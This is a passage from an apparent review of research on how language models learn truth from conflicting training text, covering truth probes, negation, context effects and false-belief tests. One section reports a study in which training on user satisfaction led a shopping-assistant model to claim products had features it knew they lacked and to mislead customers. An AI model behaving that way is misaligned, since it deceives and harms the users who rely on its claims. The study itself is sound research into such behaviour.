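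Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test how much this can improve a model. They trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. At temperature 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on.

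If every source is equally likely to have written the answer to a given question, a perfect imitator's average score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the mixture into something like a vote among the sources. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder, but if different players blunder in different ways, the good move gets more votes than any particular blunder. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature brought large gains in a small number of positions rather than a slight gain everywhere.

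A model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less from one another, so voting has less to correct. The players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, such as openings. Models trained on weaker players also reached only about 1500, so the result could also reflect a limit on what such a small network can learn.

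Krestnikov's models show the same effect in mathematics. When models with 86 million parameters wrote out their most probable solution, they solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on errors that followed a consistent rule. At 3.5 million parameters, the figures were 31.1% and 20.8%, even though the share measure found no preference for truth at that size. A model can therefore give more correct answers without assigning more probability to the truth, because the probability it gives to wrong answers is spread across so many errors that none is more probable than the correct answer.

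A model can learn the right answer even when most of its training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in 101 were then correct, while each wrong digit had about 10. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. In a test with less noise, where one wrong label was more common than the others, accuracy stayed high until that label was nearly as common as the correct one. Networks needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

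In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with written facts. They invented a world and 100 writers, each of whom was right about only 20% of it and wrong about the rest in their own way. After finetuning on the writers' text, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the writers' 20%.

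### Shared errors and who writes about what

Majority voting doesn't help when most sources make the same mistake. If 60 writers in 100 repeat one falsehood and the other 40 state the truth, a model that copies those frequencies gives the truth 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, sampling works like a majority vote, so the model almost always gives the falsehood and is less accurate than a writer picked at random.

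A shared misconception can still lose if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In their second experiment, a writer includes a fact with probability

α · s + (1 − α)

where s is the writer's accuracy on that subject and α measures how far writers keep to what they know. Suppose that 10 writers in 100 know the truth about some subject (s = 1) and the other 90 share a myth (s = 0). If everyone writes equally often (α = 0), the myth makes up 90% of the text. With α = 0.95, the experts always include the fact and the others include their version 5% of the time. That gives 10 true statements for every 4.5 false ones, so the truth makes up 69%.

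The models in this experiment became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough writers with different specialities, even though each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as writers kept more closely to their own subjects. But the procedure Abreu and colleagues describe does nothing to make non-experts agree on the same wrong fact, so it is a weak test of the shared misconceptions it is meant to address. Skill selection also depends on experts writing more about their subject than other people do, which is far from guaranteed. Lawyers probably do this for contract law, but on vaccines or the moon landing, the people who are wrong may well write the most.

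### From mathematics to ordinary text

Krestnikov also tried the comparison on two Wikipedia corpora, each with false names for people, places and other entities in half of its paragraphs. One corpus replaced each name at random with another of the same type. The other replaced a given name the same way every time, so every "France" might become "Peru". Models preferred the original paragraph to the random version in about 70% of pairs, and to the consistent version in 46% to 49%.

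Only the figure for consistent swaps can be interpreted. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, so even 100 alternatives for each would allow 10¹⁶ false paragraphs. A model that copied frequencies would give each false paragraph almost no probability and prefer the original nearly every time, so 70% is not evidence of a preference for truth. The share measure doesn't solve this problem, because even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 false versions on average. A model trained only on genuine text gave the true version 5.6% of the probability, when it should have given it nearly all. With consistent swaps, each original has only one false version, and models showed no preference for the original.

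These results suggest that a model will treat scattered mistakes very differently from coherent doctrines. People who misremember the date of a battle give many different dates, so a model can still learn the right one even if most of them are wrong. But homeopaths agree that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, and a model can learn this rule and apply it to a remedy it hasn't seen. Astrology resembles the one-digit experiment, since its claims about people vary but can be predicted from a birth date alone. Imitative falsehoods mostly belong with the doctrines, because enough people give the same wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that a filter based on disagreement between sources would also miss errors that the sources coordinate.

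The experiments may overstate how readily models learn the truth, because they use mathematics. One set of correct rules covers every mathematical problem, so a model can learn those rules even when the corpus gives conflicting answers. Most other subjects lack such a set of rules. For facts such as people's birthdays, the true answer may have no advantage over scattered errors except that it is the most common single answer.

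Conflicts that researchers create may also affect a network differently from conflicts in ordinary text. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models further on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers. GPT-2 XL seemed to settle on one answer in its middle layers, then became uncertain between the two again in the last few. Copying in activations from a model trained without the conflict often switched the answer. In a small Llama model, this worked 62% of the time for the invented biographies but only 43% for conflicts about real facts. Attention components that specialised in one of the two answers were also much more common with the invented conflicts.

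Unlike an isolated mathematics problem, ordinary text can contain independent evidence against a false doctrine, such as flight schedules that don't fit a flat Earth. Krestnikov created a rough equivalent by adding steps that checked a result against another area of mathematics. With these steps, pair accuracy against consistent errors rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the one with 86 million parameters. There is no share measurement for this experiment, so the improvement could be another effect of splitting. If the improvement is real, a model is most likely to learn a coherent false doctrine when nothing else in the corpus depends on whether the doctrine is true.

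## What probes find inside trained models: truth, fiction and what merely sounds true

Krestnikov chose every error in his corpora, so he could compare his models' preferences with their training text. Outsiders can rarely do this for large models, because the text is secret or too big to check. Researchers instead look for a truth signal in the finished model's activations.

### How to build a truth probe

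The usual starting point is a collection of paired statements that differ in one fact. "The city of Bokaro is in India", for example, goes with the same sentence about the wrong country. Researchers run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. This gives a vector h for every statement. The simplest probe subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones:

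w = mean(h, true statements) − mean(h, false statements)

score(h) = w · (h − m)

where m is the point halfway between the two averages. A positive score counts as "true". Pairing stops the probe from succeeding just because one group has longer sentences or better-known cities. Researchers then test it on pairs that they left out of training.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, trace this work to Collin Burns and colleagues, who in 2022 found a truth direction without labels by looking for a score that is consistent across a statement and its opposite. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. That same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements could also be used to classify them.

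### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who also proposed the four criteria for belief, objected that such probes can fail on statements containing "not". A probe will give the false statement "Riga is not in Latvia" a high score if it detects something closer to "these two names belong together" than to truth.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues replied in 2024 that truth takes up two dimensions in a model's activations. Write g for a general truth component and n for a component that reverses in negated sentences. The average true statement then differs from the average false one by a multiple of g + n in plain sentences and of g − n in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain sentences learns the direction g + n. When it is applied to negated sentences, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is a multiple of

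(g + n) · (g − n) = |g|² − |n|²

so it reads them backwards whenever n is longer than g.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found this reversal in two base models. Laubrock trained probes on 748 pairs of plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, measuring performance as d′, a rescaled AUC. Zero is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a negative value means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. The probes scored −1.28 on OLMo 2 7B and −1.43 on Apertus 1.5 8B. The direction apparently encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised finetuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample dialogues, the same test gave +0.69 and +3.05.

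When Laubrock trained the probe directly on negated statements, it sorted them perfectly in both base models. Laubrock takes this to mean that the models had combined the fact with the negation. But every statement in that set contains "not", so a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the names match and reversing the answer. The positive scores after finetuning are better evidence, because they came from a probe that was trained on plain sentences and also had to work on negated ones.

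### What else a probe could detect

Matching names are only one property that usually goes along with truth. A probe could also track what most people write, or how familiar a subject is. The table lists statements for which truth and these other properties don't go together.

| Statement | True? | Often written? | Familiar subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Riga is not in Estonia | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
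| A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck | No | Yes | Yes |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | Yes | Less often, and it sounds false | Yes |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | Only in a cartoon | Yes | Yes |
| Staakess is in Marbate | Neither, as both names are invented | No | No |

A fourth possibility is that the probe tracks what the current speaker would endorse. Testing this requires giving the same sentence to different speakers, so a list of isolated statements can't do it.

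Most probing datasets can't separate truth from majority opinion, because their true statements, such as that Riga is in Latvia, are also what almost everyone writes. Popular myths can separate the two because they are widely repeated but false. Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, which store whichever attribute is most frequent, would get them wrong.

Familiarity is a serious rival even for plain facts. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Ranking the English statements by how probable a model found their text, without asking about truth at all, already gave an AUC of 0.725. They then scored each claim by a difference:

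log p(claim | introduced as factual) − log p(claim | introduced as not factual)

In terms of the mixture formula, the score measures how much better a factual source would explain the claim than an unfactual one. The claim's words are the same on both sides of this comparison, so the effects of rare or common words should largely cancel. Using this score raised the English AUC to 0.778, but it worked much less well in Thai (0.60) and Hindi (0.58).

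### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-way probe has to label every sentence true or false, even a sentence about places that don't exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested such sentences in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For a third class, besides true and false, they invented the names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them.

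They added a procedure that let the two-way probes abstain when the evidence fit neither label or both. The probes still often labelled invented statements "true" or "false" with high confidence. They did the same for words such as "the" and "city" at the start of a sentence, before there was any claim to judge. Asking the models directly didn't solve the problem, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, answered "false" too often.

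Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative uses three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. A final step converts their scores into probabilities. Each probe processes all the tokens and learns which ones carry the signal, but only tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", can count. This method sorted the statements better than the two-way probes and transferred better from one subject to another.

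They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and they take this as evidence that models don't represent truth and falsehood on a single axis. This result comes partly from adding a third class, "neither". If the averages for the three classes form an equilateral triangle, the direction that separates "true" from the other two is at 120 degrees to the direction that separates "false", not 180, even though the arrangement is symmetrical. The result therefore suggests that "neither" lies off the line between true and false, but it is weak evidence on whether models represent truth and falsehood symmetrically.

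To check whether the models use these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added each one to the activations just before the end of a statement, and then subtracted it. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending of equal length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction and 0.16 for the simple difference of averages. Bürger and colleagues' direction had an effect of 0.41, even though it classified the three kinds of statement less well. A direction can therefore affect output without being a good truth detector.

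The third signal may reflect unfamiliar names rather than a lack of truth value, since only the "neither" statements contain invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements need checking against more natural unknowns. Fiction offers one such check, because a model's training text may describe a fictional place in detail.

### Familiar fiction and invented names

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added fictional statements to the same three subjects, such as statements about the location of Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. They counted these as neither true nor false, even when they are correct within the story. As a rough check on familiarity, they measured the probability that 21 open models assigned to the last part of each statement. On average,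 this probability was highest for true statements, followed by false statements about real things, fictional statements and statements with invented names.

They then put 100 fictional or invented statements into the prompt and asked the models whether an unrelated true statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the median, across models, of how often a model stopped calling a statement true when this text was added.

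| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

After a page of nonsense geography, a typical model no longer gave about half of its correct answers about real cities. Fiction had a smaller effect, possibly because a model can recognise the source. People who write about Bikini Bottom also know where India is, but a list of unknown places gives no sign that its writer does. However, the question offered "neither" as an answer, and a prompt full of invented names may simply have made models more likely to choose it.

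Dies and colleagues ran a second version with probes, in which they retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled "true" and counted how many true statements it then classified as not true. The rate stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. They see the two versions as supporting the same conclusion, but the difference in the size of the effects is hard to interpret, because retraining a probe changes nothing in the model. A linear probe with thousands of parameters can often learn to classify a new group of examples as true while still classifying the old ones correctly. The low rates therefore don't show that the model's own signal would have persisted under the prompts.

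### How context moves the signal

Measuring the activations with the context in place avoids this problem. Adarsh and colleagues did so in four post-trained models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using fact-checks, film synopses, legal texts and passages that agreed or conflicted with what a model had learned. For each statement, they told the model to write a text supporting or refuting it, and recorded the activations just before the first word. They subtracted the activations for the wrong choice from those for the right one to get a "truth vector", then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without context.

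The two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. Their directions were closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the two larger models, but never matched. Text that contradicted a model's knowledge turned the vector further than text that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did.

However, the method can't show that context changed how the models represent truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse its vector both with and without context, leaving the angle between the two vectors and their lengths unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Steering along these vectors did flip the models' output, but the angles and lengths would be identical if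 every fact in the dataset were wrong.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions for factuality through whole conversations. It found that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The change affected information relevant to the conversation but mostly not generic facts. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The paper suggests that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation.

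This is the best evidence here that a "truth" direction can track what a speaker endorses. It fits Andreas's view that a model represents the beliefs of whoever seems to be talking. A probe tested only on isolated sentences may therefore give the wrong reading twenty messages into a chat. But not every kind of role-play causes this shift. Sturgeon and colleagues' finetuning on historical characters barely moved the beliefs of the period towards "true".

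### Truth and what sounds true during pretraining

A claim can also seem true because it resembles other true claims. The test in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* separates this from truth because the obvious claims in its prompt, each with the answer "True" or "False", fit both. A model could infer from them that it should judge whether a claim is true, or whether it sounds true. The test questions then force a choice:

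- **Surprising truths** (287 questions, after 8 examples): "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper." A model that goes by plausibility answers "False".
- **Common misconceptions** (277 questions, after 100 examples): "Frogs are reptiles." A model that goes by plausibility answers "True".

The researchers ran the test on checkpoints of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. They compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, so a model couldn't fail just by answering in the wrong format. All the models jumped back and forth between favoring the true answer and favoring the plausible one. The difference between the two probabilities also jumped, so these weren't small changes that happened to reverse which answer was more probable.

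In the sample prompts the paper prints, the examples before a surprising truth are all false, and those before a misconception are all true. If the full prompts follow the same pattern, a model could also fail by repeating the last answer. The paper tests that habit separately, on arithmetic and other problems, and finds similar swings. Some of the swings between truth and plausibility might therefore reflect changes in how readily a model copies its prompt. Mixing true and false examples would settle this.

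In another of its tests, the answers to the example sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model can either do the next sum or continue the count. OLMo 3 32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Given 90 harmless details about Hitler, such as the name of his dog, the same model could name him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as who his doctor was, ranged from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

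The researchers think that general methods compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the documents in each stretch of training affect which wins. To test this, they continued pretraining a partly trained OLMo 3 32B on three selections of ordinary pretraining text. One was random, one came from text that had pushed the original model towards counting, and one came from text that had pushed it towards doing the sums. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on the random text, but each chosen selection kept it to the intended one.

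Choosing which documents a model trains on can stabilise what it learns, even when the kind of text available stays the same. The researchers tested this only on the sums, and they selected documents by their effect rather than by a property such as accuracy or register. Nobody can yet tell from the result which documents would keep a model tracking the truth.

All these tests score answers, but a checkpoint that labels a surprising true statement false might still represent it as true and fail to use that information when answering.

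### What post-training changes

Laubrock's study is about this gap between what a probe can read and what a model answers. It compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on the same prompts. The table gives the d′ of their answers to negated statements. A d′ of 4.54, the maximum, means that a model ranked all or nearly all the true statements above the false ones.

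| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training fixed the answers of four models, while the other two answered about as well as before. The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False". Post-training changed little on plain statements about a range of facts, where the base models' answers were already close to what a probe could read.

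To find where finetuning produced the improvement, Laubrock copied activations from the finetuned version of a model into its base version. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, doing the same transferred at most 23% at any layer, but copying the activations after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. Finetuning therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it mainly changed how the model gets from the statement to an answer. The phrase "represented but misread" in the paper's title fits Apertus better than OLMo 2.

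In Laubrock's tests, the same post-training also made the models worse at saying whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly near zero and sometimes clearly negative. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56.

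A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, reaching 1.73 on the chat messages, so the probe results don't establish that the models knew who wrote the texts. The information was in the words, and a probe can recover it from any sufficiently detailed record of them. Truth is different, because nothing in the sentence about Bokaro reveals which country the city is in.

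Post-training may help models judge truth but hurt their judgement of authorship because of the examples it includes. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false in OLMo 2's finetuning data, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. An experiment supports the idea that such examples matter. Laubrock finetuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts correctly labelled by who wrote them. The d′ of its answers rose to 2.18 on newspaper articles and 1.39 on textbook summaries. With random labels, both stayed near zero. On chat messages, training with correct labels made the answers worse than chance (−0.58), because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way.

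A few thousand examples, then, can determine which features in a model's activations affect its answer, but they don't guarantee that those features represent the same thing in every context.

### Assertions after training on user satisfaction

Post-training can also weaken the link between what a model takes to be true and what it asserts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like, using a version in which the reward depended on a user's immediate satisfaction.

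In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B played a shopping assistant. The customer wanted a certain feature, and only the assistant could see whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed it did.

| What the assistant could see | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

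To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its "belief", the probability it gave to "true" on a separate multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, since a consistent liar pays close attention to the truth. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

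Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model's multiple-choice answers deteriorated less than its claims to customers, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Misleading use of true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out the risks, also became more common and did customers more harm.

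None of this can come from errors in the pretraining corpus, because the facts were in the prompt and the pretraining was the same before and after. It does depend on the reward. The customers in Liang and colleagues' study said how satisfied they were before they could find out what they had bought. A developer who also rewarded accuracy would presumably get a different result.

Laubrock's results show a weakness in measuring belief with multiple-choice questions. The method still relies on the model's answers, and the Apertus base model's answers ranked negated statements backwards. A probe on the shopping assistant's activations, trained on products with and without the feature, would give a second measure of what the model represents while it makes the false claim.

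## How models tell a character's belief from the facts

A short story can separate the truth from what one person believes, which a list of isolated statements can't do. Psychologists use such stories in the false-belief task, which tests whether a reader keeps track of a character's mistaken belief. In one version, David and Marta buy wine for a party. At home, David puts the wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool. David comes back and wants to serve it. The text stops at "David thinks the wine is in the".

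The right word is "garage" because David thinks the wine is there, although it is in the fridge. Novels, news reports and gossip all depend on this distinction between what someone believes and what is true. David will act and speak according to his belief, so he will go to the garage and may accuse a neighbour of theft, but what he finds there depends on the facts. A model that keeps separate records of the world and of David's belief will therefore predict such text better than a model with a single record. But a cruder rule, such as naming the place where a character left something, would also produce "garage".

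*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts the original false-belief experiment of 1983, in which children had to point to the cupboard where a boy called Maxi would look for some chocolate. None of the three- to four-year-olds chose correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues wrote 192 passages, 16 versions of each of 12 stories, designed to detect models that rely on crude rules. In one story, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David watches her in half the versions, and only in those is "fridge" the right answer. Half the versions end with "David thinks the wine is in the" and half with an action, "David goes to get the wine from the". The versions also vary which place is mentioned first and which last. A model that always picks the first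 place, the last place or the original place would therefore get 50% right.

### Forty-one models on the same passages

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran these passages through 41 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. For each passage they calculated

score = log p(original place) − log p(new place)

and counted a positive score as a prediction that David will look in the garage.

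Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character had seen, meaning that their scores reliably shifted in the right direction between the two kinds of story. Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A model that gave "fridge" 90% when David watched the move and 70% when he missed it would be sensitive, but it would get every false-belief story wrong. Accuracy averaged 56.4% and reached 74.5% in the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. The 613 people in the 2023 study, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

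Trott and colleagues tested whether a model's size, the amount of text it had trained on or its post-training predicted its accuracy. Only size was a significant predictor, and models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher. But the trend was loose. OLMo 2 13B beat the 32B version, and seven larger models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. Post-trained models did only slightly better on average when asked a question (62%) than when given a sentence to complete (59.4%).

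### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Both people and models chose the object's original location more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get". This bias makes their answers more accurate when David missed the move and less accurate when he saw it.

"Think" is a non-factive verb, like "believes" in the sentence about Lois Lane and Superman. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it, so "thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. If writers use "thinks" mostly for doubtful or false beliefs, a model can learn that association from text.

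Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same passages and found that larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from OLMo 2 models at the end of their main pretraining.

| Did David see the move? | Ending | Right answer | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "thinks" | Garage | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
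| No | "goes to get" | Garage | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Yes | "thinks" | Fridge | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Yes | "goes to get" | Fridge | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |

After "thinks", the 13B model chose the garage 94% of the time when David had missed the move and 81% of the time when he had watched it. Because it usually chose the garage in both cases, the 94% is weak evidence that it understood false beliefs. The action endings give better evidence of belief tracking. With those endings, the 32B model was right in 83% of false-belief stories and 75% of true-belief ones, and a fixed preference for one place could not produce both results.

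To test the effect of the verb more directly, Kouwenhoven and colleagues subtracted a 7B model's activations on action endings from its activations on "thinks" endings. Adding this "think vector" to the activations on action endings made the model more accurate on false-belief stories and less accurate on true-belief ones, as the verb itself does. Subtracting it improved the answers to true-belief stories that ended with "thinks". The vector comes from only two kinds of ending, so it might not represent non-factive verbs in general.

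Trott and colleagues use the bias to ask how far word statistics could explain human reasoning about beliefs. The word "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected the typical model, putting them at the 49th percentile of the models' range. What the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. They conclude that word statistics can in principle account for the average size of the bias, but not for the whole human ability. This may be because the bias is a response to a single word, while the full task requires a reader to work out who was present and what they saw.

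The evidence that text can teach the bias is stronger than the evidence that it can't teach the rest. A single text-trained model with the bias shows that text can teach it, though people may acquire it in some other way. Models that fall short can't show that text could never teach the rest, particularly when larger models seem to come closer. Trott and colleagues limit their claim to the models they tested and acknowledge that the best closed models might do better. But even the tested models had trained on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so word statistics seem at best an inefficient way to learn what most children can do by age nine.

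### When belief tracking appears in training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia to track how the ability to tell a character's belief from the facts develops during training. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, did not improve either, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, which were larger and also trained on trillions of tokens, rose above chance, towards the end of their main pretraining.

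Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who used a different selection of checkpoints, found that OLMo 2 first scored above chance on false belief earlier, about an eighth of the way through training. By then the model had long since passed 80% on a grammar test. Its grammar score stayed stable afterwards, while its false-belief score kept fluctuating.

Late in training, the 13B model's accuracy on false-belief stories with an action ending rose suddenly, and its accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped at the same point. A growing preference for the original place would cause both changes, so some of the gain probably came from a shift in the model's default answer. Post-training then improved the model most on false-belief stories with an action ending, where the verb gives no cue, but it did not remove the bias from "thinks".

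Rivière and colleagues also changed the last sentence of each passage to ask about Marta. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13B model gave "garage" the higher probability. It also favoured "garage" when David had missed the move, as if Marta shared his false belief.

Other new endings tested plain facts, such as where an object was at the end of the story or who had moved it. The 13B model learned to answer most of these earlier and better than questions about belief, as one would expect if it had to understand the events before working out who knew about them. But it could not reliably name who had first put the object away, and tended to name the person who moved it later. It could therefore predict that David would look in the garage without being able to say that David had put the wine there. Rewording these questions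 to make them more alike gave the same pattern. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than one coherent ability to track beliefs.

### Records of belief inside the model

A model might have a record of a character's belief but fail to use it, so wrong answers don't show that the record is missing. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for these records in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained probes to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

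Many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, encoded whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. Noor's belief is a harder test because neither the kind of milk nor the phrase "does not see" is enough to determine the answer. "Oat milk" matches her belief only if she missed the swap, so those heads must encode some combination of the two.

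Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in a direction that stood for "Noor believes this and it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Mistral got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. Pushing the activations in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, representations of other people's beliefs also shift when irrelevant details of the prompt change, while representations of the facts are fairly stable.

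A probe doesn't explain how a model finds the right belief when a question arrives. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama 3 70B and found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On their account, the model takes four steps:

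1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second.
2. At each drink's token, it stores the IDs of the character and container that belong with that drink.
3. At the end of the question, it uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find the ID of the matching drink, here "second".
4. It uses that ID to look back at the drink's token and retrieve "coffee".

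The best evidence comes from copying activations at the last token from another story into the original one. In the other story, Carla came first and her drink was tea. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so by then it had retrieved the word. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activations meant "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story was beer.

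If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to connect what she did to what he believes. Prakash and colleagues told the models to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something, so most of these stories test missing beliefs rather than false ones. They also chose only cases that the model answered correctly. However, they also found the mechanism in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, some of which involve false beliefs.

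In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used text in which a belief conflicts with a fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 models, they found a "value slot" that holds a colour and a "router" at the end of the question that determines whether the model reports Anna's colour or the real one.

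Steele and colleagues found a small set of directions in a model's activations that controlled its answers about what a character, Anna, believed. Swapping activations along these directions changed the model's answers about reality about 87% to 95% as effectively, which suggests that it handles belief and reality in much the same way. The same directions also controlled its answers both when the text stated a belief outright and when the model had to infer the belief from what a character saw. A model can therefore use one representation for beliefs it learns from reported speech and from narrated action.

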